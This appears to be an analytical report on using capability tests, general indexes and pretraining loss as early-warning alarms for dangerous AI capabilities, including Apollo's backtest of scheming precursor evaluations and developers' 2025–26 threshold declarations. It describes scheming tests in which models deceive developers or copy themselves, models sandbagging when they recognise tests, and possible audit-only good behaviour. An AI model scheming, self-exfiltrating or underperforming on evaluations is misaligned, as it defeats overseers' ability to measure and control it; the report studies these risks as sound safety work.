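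| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| After September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

In this account, the factor was strongest when all developers relied on larger models and more data. It weakened as developers specialised, particularly once some models learned to reason at length before answering. A second component accounts for about 35% of the variance in the last period, and Krakauer interprets it as a contrast between deep search and broad recall.

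The 64% is very weak evidence, because with only four models almost any correlation can appear by chance. Across four models, even four unrelated benchmarks would produce a first component that explains around 60% of the variance on average. Krakauer acknowledges that parallel analysis can't be run on this period. In the seven other analyses, parallel analysis never supported a second factor.

The fall between the two middle periods is better evidence. With graduate-level science added as a fifth benchmark, the share dropped from 92% to 77%. Each period had seven models. Krakauer argues that release dates can't explain the drop, because the later period lasted only six months, and concludes that the models really had diverged.

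A narrower spread of $g$ could also explain the fall. With five benchmarks, a share of 92% implies an average correlation of 0.90, and a share of 77% implies 0.71. Halving the spread of $g$ would lower the correlation by about that much if the benchmark-specific parts of the scores stayed the same size. The earlier period included both GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B Chat, the weakest model in the five-benchmark sample, so a much narrower spread afterwards would not be surprising. Average scores also rose from 59% to 80%, which left strong models less room to differ on the easier tests.

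Krakauer also removed the first component and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, averaging −0.24. Krakauer interprets this as a trade-off between skills. But removing a component that weights five benchmarks almost equally makes each model's remaining scores add up to nearly zero, so a high score on one benchmark must be offset by lower scores on others. The average correlation would therefore be about −0.25 even without a trade-off.

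School arithmetic and programming stayed positively correlated, as did competition mathematics and graduate-level science, while correlations between tests from different pairs were mostly negative. This could reflect a real difference between carrying out procedures and reasoning. However, the first pair contains the easier tests, and scores that level off at different points can produce a second component on their own.

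When Krakauer added models one at a time and kept all the earlier ones, the first component's share on the four benchmarks never fell below 90%. The early models keep the spread wide, so a pooled analysis like this could hide a change among the most capable models.

### What larger samples show

Newer and larger analyses don't show the general factor splitting into several. In Zhu's data from July 2026, nearly two years after reasoning models arrived, the first component accounted for 79.4% of the variance across 96 entries. The second had a variance of 0.91, below the 1.57 needed to retain it under parallel analysis. Haznitrama and colleagues also found a single factor across 156 models.

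These results are evidence against a general collapse of the correlation, but weaker evidence about the most capable models. Release date still accounted for about half of the variation in Zhu's main factor, so the sample contains models of quite different strength. The scores also had some structure that one factor didn't capture. Predicting scores on work-like benchmarks from three factors instead of a single average reduced the typical error by about 9%, although three factors did worse than the average when Zhu used decision-tree methods.

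Comparisons between weaker and stronger models have produced conflicting results. *Dynamic Evaluation of Large Language Models by Meta Probing Agents* (2024) found stronger correlations between abilities in larger models, the opposite of what Spearman's law predicts, but it tested only two or three models in each size group.

Sha and Zhao sorted thousands of models from the Open LLM Leaderboard by average score and calculated an effective number of dimensions for 500 models at a time. This number is 1 if a single component accounts for all the variance and 6 if the six benchmarks vary independently. It fell from 2.65 among the weakest models to 1.40 among fairly strong ones, then rose to 2.52 among the strongest. If the remaining components share the leftover variance equally, the first component explains about 59%, 84% and 60% of the variance in these three groups.

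Correlations on this leaderboard strengthened with ability for most of the range and weakened only at the top. Sha and Zhao suggest that they weakened there because the leading models came from developers with different training priorities. The strengthening across the rest of the range persisted when they rescaled every benchmark to have the same variance within each group. But correlations don't depend on units, so rescaling can't rule out range restriction, in which a group of models has weak correlations because their general ability is nearly equal. The leaderboard also covers only open models, many of them small variants of one another.

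*Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about the most capable current models. Lin and Lin took 19 models released since the start of October 2026 and compared pairs from the upper half that ranked within three places of each other. For each of nine benchmarks, they used the other eight to predict which model in a pair would score higher. The predictions were right about 71% of the time, and 69% with four benchmarks instead of eight.

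For randomly chosen pairs, 71% would correspond to a correlation of about 0.6. But Lin and Lin deliberately chose models that were close together, so the correlation across all the leading models is probably higher. Ordinary scores still help to rank close competitors, but they get the order wrong more than a quarter of the time.

### Telling lost spread from real specialisation

Some of the disagreement among top models comes from the tests. In *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), Zhu examined five benchmarks question by question and found that each gave the least information about the models at the top of its range. Lin and Lin compared pairs of models that had both scored at least 95% on competition mathematics problems and differed by one correct answer. On a second set of answers to the same problems, the order reversed in eight of 32 comparisons. Small differences near a benchmark's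 ceiling can therefore look like specialisation when they are mostly noise. Harder questions and repeated runs would reduce this problem.

An evaluator can detect real specialisation by measuring the scatter, which is how far models' scores in a domain differ from what their general level predicts, in points on a fixed scale. The leaders have specialised if the scatter grows. If the correlation drops while the scatter stays the same, they have only become more alike in general ability.

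The safety margin an alarm needs depends on which explanation is right. Suppose the correlation is 0.9 across all models but 0.53 among the leading ones. If the leading models' narrower spread in general ability explains the whole difference, the typical prediction error is still 0.44 standard deviations, and a margin of about 0.7 standard deviations covers 95% of cases. If their spread in general ability is the same as in the whole population, the typical error must be 3.3 times as large, and the margin would have to be about 2.4 standard deviations.

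There is some evidence that leading developers' models have real specialisms. Claude models, for example, tend to do better on agentic tasks than on visual ones. But nobody appears to have published a comparison of the scatter in dangerous-capability scores between leading and weaker models. Epoch AI's cyber and general indexes could be used to make that comparison for hacking.

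## How precursor tests and general measures perform as alarms

A test score can serve as an alarm only if a developer has a rule that ties it to an action, such as starting work on safeguards once a model scores 50% on a virology test. The rule fails if a model becomes dangerous without triggering it (a miss) or if it is triggered and no danger follows (a false alarm). Even a correct alarm is of little use if its lead time is shorter than the time needed to build the safeguards.

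### Misses, false alarms and safety buffers

The miss rate is the share of dangerous models that fail to set off the alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of safe models that do set it off. Lowering the alarm level reduces misses but adds false alarms, so the right level depends on how much harm each mistake does. If missing a dangerous model would do fifty times as much harm as an unnecessary investigation, then a model is worth investigating whenever it has more than a one-in-fifty chance of being dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum likewise says developers may choose to investigate too many models, because missing a harmful capability is worse than running extra tests.

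False alarms are hard to count when an alarm is meant to give early warning. An alarm that gives six months' notice has to go off for a model that is still safe, so it looks like a false alarm in a table of current models. It is one only if no dangerous model follows, and finding that out may take months or years.

In the earlier example with growth of 15 points a year and a correlation of 0.9, the alarm level had to be 14 points below the danger level. That buffer did not account for improvements in elicitation after the test. The Forum recommends allowing for these because people often find better prompts and tools in the months after a release. If these improvements could add 3 points to the same model's score, the buffer would need to be 17 points. A developer can also give each test result an expiry date and repeat the test.

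### Triggers built from ordinary benchmarks

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template policy for developers whose models are well behind the leaders. Such a developer can skip expensive testing if its models meet three conditions. They must score below a general capability threshold on every listed benchmark of knowledge, mathematics and programming. They must also score below "pre-hazard" thresholds on inexpensive tests related to the dangers, such as questions about laboratory protocols or a search for flaws in software. Finally, they must not have been specially trained on chemical or biological data.

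Reaching one threshold on any benchmark triggers full testing. This reduces misses, because a dangerous model would have to score low on every benchmark to avoid full testing. But each added benchmark is another chance of a false alarm.

METR leaves the threshold scores blank, but advises setting the pre-hazard thresholds well below the scores of human experts and reference models. On ProtocolQA, a test of laboratory protocols, it lists 79% for human experts, 73.1% for OpenAI's o1-preview and 57.4% for GPT-4o. If a developer set its alarm at 50%, the alarm would be 29 percentage points below the expert score. OpenAI released o1-preview four months after GPT-4o, and it scored nearly 16 points higher. At that pace, scores would rise from 50% to 79% in about seven months.

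Once a model exceeds any of these thresholds, the developer has to run a full evaluation of dangerous capabilities. It repeats the evaluation at least every six months, and whenever a model uses at least four times as much effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) as the last one it fully evaluated. If the developer can't confirm within four weeks of starting an evaluation that its security is good enough, it stops development. Before each increase in scale, it has to write a safety case, an argument that the next model won't cross a threshold without the right safeguards, and get a third party to approve it.

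The template also asks developers to publish two sets of benchmark scores for each danger. The first set contains early warning thresholds, scores below which the developer is confident that a model isn't dangerous. The second contains the scores the developer would expect from a dangerous model. Outsiders could then see the buffer between the two and check how quickly new models cross it.

The Forum describes a different kind of trigger, called leading indicators. These are measurements that take few resources and that a developer repeats while a model is still training, such as benchmark scores or how well the model predicts scientific text. The developer looks for a large departure from the pattern of earlier generations. Such a departure leads to more thorough testing, and possibly to tighter security for the rest of the training run.

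An alarm that responds only to jumps can miss steady progress. If each model is slightly better than the one before, none stands out, yet the fifth may be far more capable than the last one tested thoroughly. METR's rule avoids this by comparing each model with the last one that had a full evaluation, so small gains add up.

### Apollo's case for precursory capabilities

In February 2025 Apollo Research argued that developers should use precursor tests much more. Its paper *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) defines a precursory capability as a skill a model needs to carry out some dangerous action. Apollo arranged these skills on a scale from basic ones to those just short of a "red line". Under its proposal, developers would tell government AI safety institutes as soon as they found one of these skills in a model, before releasing the model, and the institutes would alert each other.

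Apollo also wanted companies to write precursory capabilities into their safety policies as tripwires. It thought existing thresholds were too vague and too far apart, and that a finer scale would trigger safeguards earlier and make it easier for outsiders to check whether a company had crossed a threshold. It suggested that the Frontier Model Forum begin by finding a preliminary consensus among developers.

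Like any precursor test, such a tripwire fails if the skill turns out not to be necessary.

### The backtest

Five months later, Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) backtested Apollo's own precursor tests against the capability they were supposed to precede. It is a research note, and Apollo describes the analysis as less rigorous than a full paper.

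Apollo built the precursor tests in May 2024 and relied on them in its assessment of GPT-4o. Some test whether a model can reason about itself. In one, the model has to write an email containing a particular word, but a filter garbles that word whenever the model writes it. The model has to notice this and remove the word from the filter's list. Other tests require the model to keep track of what someone else knows. For example, a user planning a party wants the sex of their baby to remain a surprise, so the model has to order the supplies and delete the emails that reveal the sex, without mentioning it.

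The tests for scheming followed in December 2024. Each one gives a model a goal and then lets it discover that its developers or users want something different. The test measures whether the model will deceive or undermine them to pursue the goal, for instance by copying itself to another computer.

Each test had an easy, a medium and a hard version, with fewer hints at each level. In the easy version of the email test, the prompt explains that there is a filter and where to find its list. The medium version suggests trying the word first and looking for clues. The hard version gives no hints. Apollo ran each of 22 models 100 times on each test, so the standard error of any success rate is at most 5 percentage points.

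Apollo first checked whether models scored lower on harder versions of the tests. From easy to medium, scores fell in 75.9% of cases for the precursors and rose in 8.3%. For the scheming tests, they fell in 55.3% and rose in 7.9%. The remaining cases were ties. From medium to hard, ties were much more common because many models scored zero on both versions.

It then compared both sets of tests with general capability, using an index from Artificial Analysis. The index had a correlation of 0.816 with the precursor scores and 0.412 with the scheming scores, and only the scheming correlation was not statistically significant. If the calculation included all 22 models, the 95% confidence intervals are about 0.60 to 0.92 for the precursor scores and −0.01 to 0.71 for the scheming scores.

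These two numbers already suggest that the precursors would be a poor alarm. If the precursor and scheming scores have only the shared factor $g$ in common, and the index measures $g$ well, their correlation with each other is the product of the two:

$$0.816 \times 0.412 \approx 0.34$$

The square of this correlation implies that precursor scores would account for about 11% of the variance in scheming scores, while the general index would account for 17%. A precursor test is worth building only if it shares something with the target beyond general capability. Otherwise, a free public index would predict the target better.

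In its main test, Apollo looked for alarm levels that would have worked. For each difficulty, it tried 100 pairs of levels, combining ten for the precursors with ten for the scheming tests. A model counts as a miss if it exceeds the scheming level without having reached the precursor level. Some pairs had few misses, but often for trivial reasons. For example, one pair set the scheming level at 0.85, so high that there was little to miss. Many pairs had misses when the precursor level was at or above the scheming level. Apollo judged that the error rates would be "unacceptably bad" where the stakes are high.

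Even a perfect pair would have been weak evidence, because Apollo could choose the best of 100 pairs after seeing the results. The number of models also limits what any such backtest can show. If five models exceed the danger level and the alarm catches all five, the true miss rate could still be as high as 45%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%, an evaluator would need the alarm to catch 59 dangerous models with no misses.

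If the precursor skill comes first, models should also score higher on the precursor tests than on the scheming tests. They mostly did in the easy and medium versions, but not in the hard ones. A linear fit predicted scheming scores from precursor scores poorly overall, though it worked best for the easy versions. Apollo concluded that the easy precursors were somewhat useful and that the hard ones were neutral or misleading.

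### Why the precursors predicted so little

Apollo attributes part of the failure to the design of the hard tasks. To solve the hard email test, a model needs the unusual insight that something is changing its own output. Very capable models often don't check for this and score zero. But a model doesn't need that insight to deceive its developers, so the task was measuring something that isn't a precursor to scheming. If a model schemes successfully but fails the precursor test, that is direct evidence that the skill isn't necessary, or at least that the test is flawed.

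The zeros also create a floor effect. A model that fails all 100 attempts could still have a true success rate of up to 3%, so a test full of zeros can't distinguish a model with no ability from one that succeeds occasionally. Even a well-designed task would have this problem if it were too hard for the available models. A developer could fix that by giving partial credit or adding hints, but neither would help if the task measured the wrong skill.

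The third explanation is that the scheming tests partly measure propensity, which earlier evidence suggested is only weakly related to general capability. The hints in these tests affect propensity as well as difficulty. In the easy version, the prompt tells the model to pursue its goal at all costs, asks it to consider whether the developers share that goal, and suggests copying itself elsewhere. The hard version keeps only the first of these. A model that schemes only in the easy version may be just as able to scheme in the hard one.

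A rough calculation suggests that propensity could matter a great deal. Suppose the ability to scheme correlates with $g$ as strongly as the precursor scores do, and everything else that affects the scheming scores is unrelated to $g$. Ability would then explain only about a quarter of the variance in those scores ((0.412/0.816)² ≈ 0.25), and propensity and noise would explain the rest. The precursor scores could then predict reasonably well whether a model is able to scheme, but poorly whether it does.

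These explanations have different implications for other dangers. If propensity is the main cause, the backtest is weak evidence about biology or hacking, where developers want to know the most a model can do. Apollo thinks separating ability from propensity still makes sense for automated research. Poor task design and floor effects, by contrast, could occur in any domain. A developer could find out how much propensity contributes by explicitly telling models to carry out each step of a scheme and checking whether the precursors predict their success.

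### Testing the target directly

After the backtest, Apollo recommended that evaluators try to test the dangerous capability itself before they build a precursor test. This was a big change from February, when it wanted precursors to trigger both government alerts and company safeguards. It didn't abandon precursors, since a direct test isn't always possible, and it warned against drawing broad conclusions from one small set of tests.

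Testing directly for a dangerous capability removes the risk of choosing the wrong precursor, but it gives no lead time if the alarm goes off only when a model already has the capability. Easier versions of the same test can restore some warning. For example, a simulated attack on a company network has many steps, so a developer can set the alarm to go off when a model completes half of them. Jumps in capability between releases can still reduce this warning, and a model that gets past one difficult step may then complete all the rest at once.

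Evaluators can't run a full direct test in biology, so they will still need precursor tests. A backtest like Apollo's is an easy way to find the bad ones, because it uses only scores that a developer probably already has.

### Why several alarms may add little

A developer that doesn't trust any one test can run several. How much this helps depends on whether the tests make the same mistakes. Suppose $n$ tests measure a danger equally well, each with an error variance of $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two tests have a correlation of $\rho$. The error variance of their average is

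$$\frac{\sigma^2\,\big(1 + (n-1)\rho\big)}{n}$$

With independent errors, it would be $\sigma^2$ divided by the number of tests. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent alarms:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Five tests with a correlation of 0.8 are therefore worth 5/4.2, or about 1.2 independent ones.

| Correlation between errors | Five tests are worth | Any number of tests is worth at most |
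|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | No limit |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

In this formula, $\rho$ is the correlation between the tests' errors, not their scores. Two perfect tests of the same danger would have perfectly correlated scores but no errors. Errors become correlated when the same problem affects the tests, such as the poor scaffolding discussed earlier or a model that recognises every test and deliberately underperforms.

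The formula applies to an average of the scores. A developer that acts when any one of its tests goes off, as in METR's template, does somewhat better. Suppose each of five tests misses 20% of dangerous models. If their errors are independent, all five miss a dangerous model only 0.03% of the time. If the errors are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.8, all five miss it about 7% of the time, which is well below 20% but more than 200 times the rate for independent errors.

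A different kind of test can therefore add more information than many similar ones. Adding a sixth test with the same weakness raises the effective number of tests from 1.19 to 1.20. Adding one that is equally accurate but has independent errors raises it to 2.19, if the developer gives that test enough weight. A trial with human participants could be such a test if the others are automated benchmarks.

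#### Detection rates and delay

Repeating an imperfect test can also help, but it costs time. Suppose a developer tests every $\tau$ months and each test has a probability $p$ of detecting that a model has passed the alarm level. On average, the first test comes half an interval after the crossing, and the developer needs $1/p$ tests to detect it. The average delay is

$$\tau\left(\frac{1}{p} - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

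With a test every three months, the average delay is 1.8 months at a detection rate of 90%, 4.5 months at 50%, and 10.5 months at 25%. If the danger follows the alarm level by 8 months, as in the earlier example, a developer has on average about 6 months left to prepare at the 90% rate and 3.5 months at the 50% rate. At the 25% rate, the developer learns of the warning sign on average 2.5 months after the danger has arrived.

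This calculation assumes that each test's chance of success is independent of earlier results. If a test missed because the evaluator's software was poor, the next one will probably miss for the same reason, and testing more often won't shorten the delay much. The detection rate should rise as models get further past the alarm level, but this helps only if the alarm level is well below the dangerous level.

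### Training compute as a trigger

With a general measure, no one has to guess which precursor matters. Training compute is the one already written into law. California's and New York's laws on advanced AI apply to models that took more than $10^{26}$ calculations to train, and some developers use a compute limit to decide which models can skip dangerous-capability tests.

Compute has become a poor alarm because algorithms have improved so much. Anthropic used fewer than $10^{26}$ calculations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the most capable at the time, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report in the Chinese technology press. Anthropic has been asking since June for a compute threshold of $10^{25}$. A lower threshold would catch these models, but better algorithms would gradually make it obsolete too.

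### The case for pretraining loss

OpenAI has proposed a measure that takes better algorithms into account. During pretraining, a model reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its loss measures how badly it did:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens and $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the model gave each correct token a probability of 0.5, its loss would be 0.69. Perplexity is $e^L$, which in this case is 2, so the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower values are better for both loss and perplexity.

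In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. He suggested that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

Loss is attractive as an alarm because it summarises a wide range of abilities in one number and doesn't saturate as benchmarks do. It could also respond to abilities that nobody has thought to test. Developers get some lead time too, because they can measure loss before reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. Even *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's reply to the proposal, calls loss an excellent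 research tool that can help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

OpenAI published the losses of 13 models on unseen code from its own software. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68. But it had no way to predict which abilities would appear at which loss, so a company would have to choose its loss limits partly by guesswork.

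The pace of improvement has also changed abruptly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's loss fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. OpenAI's best unreleased model had a loss of 0.732 in November 2026. Reaching 0.70 would take about a year and a half at the old pace and about two and a half months at the new one. So a buffer that was generous in 2025 could be much too small now.

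### What loss leaves out

Anthropic's main objection is that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. The evidence comes from OpenAI's published losses and the same models' scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. 机器之心 gives these figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
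| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose 22 points while the loss hardly moved. At 15 points a year, that is nearly 18 months of progress. Anthropic's models show a smaller version of the same pattern. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5. The choice of index makes little difference. On Epoch AI's public version, o1 scores 142.7 and o3 scores 147.1, a slightly smaller but still clear gap.

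Suppose a company had set a loss limit of 0.89 to catch any model that would score above 145. Among four models, the limit would have produced one false alarm (GPT-4.5, which scored only 137) and one miss (o3, which scored 149).

Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that, according to Kaplan, loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but not an upper one. A model with a very low loss is probably at least fairly capable, while a model with a higher loss may or may not be. An early warning needs an upper bound on capability. METR's template defines early warning thresholds as scores below which a developer can be confident that a model is safe, and no level of loss seems to justify that confidence for a model that has had extensive reinforcement learning.

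OpenAI concedes part of this point, acknowledging in its own post that reasoning at length before answering does not lower a model's perplexity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little on this measure, though GPT-5.2 came almost three years later. Pachocki's proposal also included other measurements, so the objection applies most strongly to a limit based on loss alone.

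The two measures have since diverged in the other direction too. OpenAI's loss has fallen much faster in 2026, but the trends in Epoch AI's index and a similar one from METR did not change at the same time. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), three METR researchers hypothesize that this is because models also differ in how well they use a long answer. If so, the index rises when either prediction or the use of long answers improves, and OpenAI's progress has shifted from the use of long answers to prediction. Whatever the reason, a developer can't assume that a given fall in loss will always correspond to the same gain in ability.

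### How much a limit on loss would slow progress

A limit that misses some progress may still be worthwhile if it catches the rest. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov, November 2026) estimated how much progress such a limit misses. Ivanov fitted a linear equation to data on 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, predicting each model's ECI from its release date and its base model's perplexity. The equation accounted for 90% of the variance in ECI.

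At a fixed perplexity, the models gained 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), while the best open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year over the same period. Progress at fixed perplexity was therefore 52% as fast, with an interval of 35% to 75%. If the same rates held under a limit, a gain of 10 points would take about 17 months instead of 9.

Ivanov treats this as the most a limit could achieve, and doubts whether the result carries over to the leading closed models. Companies under a limit would have a strong incentive to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which could push the rate at fixed perplexity above 6.9 points a year. The sample is small, and analyzing one developer's models at a time changed the estimate considerably, although 52% was always within the margin of error.

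OpenAI measured loss on code, so one criticism of its data is that the recent fall in loss could merely reflect more training on code. Ivanov's analysis answers this criticism because it covers perplexity on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, and the result was about the same for all three.

### Gaming the measure

Companies could also deliberately raise their models' loss to stay within a limit. In an extreme example from Ivanov, a model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity because it assigns zero probability to some tokens, but it could still be extremely capable. Kaplan lists more practical methods that could make the loss look worse without weakening the finished model, such as changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training or adding a second training objective.

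A company could manipulate its model's loss and lose almost no business, because customers don't buy a model for its loss. Lowering a score on a general index is harder, because the company would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results, and an auditor could discover the lie. This is a good reason to base a binding limit on an index. It matters less for a company that uses loss privately as a warning, since it would only be fooling itself.

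Loss is also hard to compare between companies because, as Mowshowitz notes, it depends on the text used and on how a model divides it into tokens. Claude's loss of 0.279 and GPT-4o's 0.904 come from different data and different units, so they can't be compared. Measuring loss on a shared set of unseen text, in a unit that doesn't depend on tokens, would solve most of this problem. Ivanov has already used such a unit for open models.

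Anthropic also argues that a limit on loss could make AI less safe by encouraging companies to train smaller models with more intensive reinforcement learning. In its automated audits of four recent Claude models, misaligned behaviour fell as the pretrained model got stronger, from a score of 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this result preliminary. Fable 5.2 was the most likely of the four to recognise that it was being tested, so its better behaviour may be limited to the audit. OpenAI, by contrast, worries that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for human or automated monitors to read.

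Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with a general index taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent evaluators working inside the companies would check the figures. The four measures have different weaknesses, so their errors should be less correlated than those of four similar benchmarks. Loss gives earlier warning than the general index, because a developer can measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, while the index that would have caught o3 can only be measured on a finished model.

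## The order in which developers' thresholds were crossed in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish reports on whether new models have reached the companies' thresholds, and the dates allow a rough check on the growth model. Anthropic and OpenAI both declared a crossing in biology first, in mid-2025, and one in cyber seven to eleven months later. In early 2026 neither had declared a crossing in automated AI research. Most alarms came three to five months before the crossings, but the biggest jump in hacking ability, in Claude Mythos Preview, came with no matching alarm.

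### What each company declared

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025 (Wu, 2025). The company judged that this model didn't need stronger protection against misuse for weapons, but warned that near-future models might. Claude Opus 4 followed in May 2025 with that protection. The protection included classifiers that block requests for help with weapons, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's weights.

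Anthropic activated AI Safety Level 3 protections for Opus 4 without having determined that the model needed them. It did so early to test and refine the protections before they became necessary, and it reserved the right to remove them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) also describes the work as preparation for models the company expected soon.

In February 2025, the same month as Anthropic's biology warning, OpenAI warned that its models were close to helping novices make known biological threats. The warning appeared in the system card for deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code, as High in biology. It said this was a precaution and that it had no definitive evidence the model had reached that level. It took the same precaution for cybersecurity in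 February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model.

In Google DeepMind's 2025 reports, some models reached alert thresholds, but none crossed the capability thresholds themselves. Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyber by June 2025, and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the one for biological and related weapons in August.

Anthropic's cyber decision in April 2026 differed from all of these. The company restricted Claude Mythos Preview because its tests had shown a dangerous ability, and it notes that its scaling policy didn't require the restriction. The table includes this as a crossing because Anthropic changed its release plans in response to the test results.

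| Developer and domain | Early warning | Safeguards switched on | Model that triggered them | Shown, or not ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology | February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Not ruled out |
| OpenAI, biology | February 2025, deep research | July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Not ruled out |
| Google DeepMind, biology | August 2025, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | No crossing declared in 2025 | None | Alert only |
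| Anthropic, cyber | None for exploit development | April 2026, restricted release | Claude Mythos Preview | Shown |
| OpenAI, cyber | November 2025, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Not ruled out |
| Google DeepMind, cyber | By June 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro | No crossing declared in 2025 | None | Alert only |
| Anthropic, AI research | November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 | Sabotage risk reports, promised November 2025 | None by April 2026 | Judged not crossed, with falling confidence |
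| OpenAI, AI research | None | No crossing declared by February 2026 | None | Judged below High |
| Google DeepMind, AI research | None | No crossing declared in 2025 | None | Judged not reached |

OpenAI's Astra has since reached the Critical level in cyber. Epoch AI had scored a model of that name by September 2026, so the step from High to Critical probably took at most about seven months.

### The gaps between domains and between developers

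OpenAI's gap between biology and cyber was about seven months, and Anthropic's was about ten and a half. In each domain, the two companies were about two months apart, with Anthropic first in biology and OpenAI first in cyber.

The domain therefore affected when a threshold was crossed much more than the developer did. The growth model produces this pattern when the thresholds are far apart and the leading developers are close together. If general capability grows by 15 points a year, the gaps between domains correspond to about 9 to 13 points and the gaps between developers to about 2.5. None of the four releases that triggered safeguards gave a company its first crossing in two domains at once. The release-jump formula predicts this when thresholds are further apart than a typical jump.

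Google DeepMind's alerts came in the opposite order, with cyber about two months before biology. This is weak evidence that dangerous capabilities arrived in that order, because an alert threshold can be much closer to the critical level in one domain than in another.

These dates record companies' decisions, which may come well before or after a capability appears. Three of the four crossings were precautionary. In April 2026, nearly a year after Opus 4, Anthropic still found it hard to be confident whether even Mythos Preview had crossed the first biology threshold. If only demonstrated abilities count, Anthropic's order reverses, because it had shown a dangerous ability in cyber but not yet in biology. OpenAI's two declarations are easier to compare because both were precautionary, so the seven-month gap between them is better evidence that biology came first.

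The two-month gap in cyber may reflect policy more than ability. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, while Anthropic put Claude Opus 4.6 on general release. AISI ran both models on its 32-step simulated network attack, and *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Opus 4.6 had the second-best average, behind only Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6 was therefore at least as capable as GPT-5.3-Codex on this test, even though it had no High label.

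The short gaps between companies could reflect imitation as well as similar ability, because developers read each other's reports. After Anthropic activated its biology protections, a competitor with similar test results would have found it harder to justify launching without them. Four crossings are too few to tell how much each factor contributed.

### How much warning the alarms gave

Anthropic issued its biology warning three months before it switched on the safeguards. OpenAI issued its warnings five months before in biology and about three months before in cyber. If safeguards took six months to build, as in the earlier example, a company that started work only at the warning would have been late in all three cases.

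Both companies still had safeguards ready at launch, so either the work took less than six months or they started it before the alarm. A company can also delay a model's release until its safeguards are finished, so almost any alarm will look early enough in the public record.

Anthropic had a longer warning for its automated research threshold. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 roughly reached the benchmark scores below which the company could easily rule out that the threshold had been crossed, and more than four months later Anthropic still judged that it hadn't been. But once models passed those scores, the benchmarks didn't show how far they were from the threshold.

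Anthropic responded by promising a report on sabotage risk for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. If a company does the safety work when a model reaches a warning level below the threshold, it no longer has to determine exactly when the threshold is crossed. Anthropic prepared a sabotage report for Opus 4.6 even though it judged that the model had not crossed the threshold.

Anthropic's warning failed for cyber capabilities. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) recall in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that in March 2026 the company described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. That was accurate, since Opus 4.6 almost never produced a working exploit by itself. However, Anthropic had been using an early version of Mythos Preview internally since 24 February, 19 days after it released Opus 4.6. Outsiders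 who read the March statement would have been reassured about the public model without learning anything about the next one.

Early signs during training suggested to Anthropic that Mythos Preview would be very capable overall. The company was concerned enough to hold its first 24-hour alignment review before wide internal use. These signs of general capability gave useful warning, but they came from the dangerous model itself and only about six weeks before the public announcement.

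### Mythos Preview on the general index

Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, fitted to about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. To look for acceleration, it fits two straight lines to the models that set new records, with the lines meeting at a chosen model. The later line's slope divided by the earlier line's slope measures how much progress has sped up.

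| Model where the lines meet | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

The second estimate is much less reliable because the later line depends on only two models, announced 61 days apart. An error of one point in either score would change the slope by 6 points a year. Anthropic also had few benchmarks hard enough for Mythos Preview, so its score is very uncertain.

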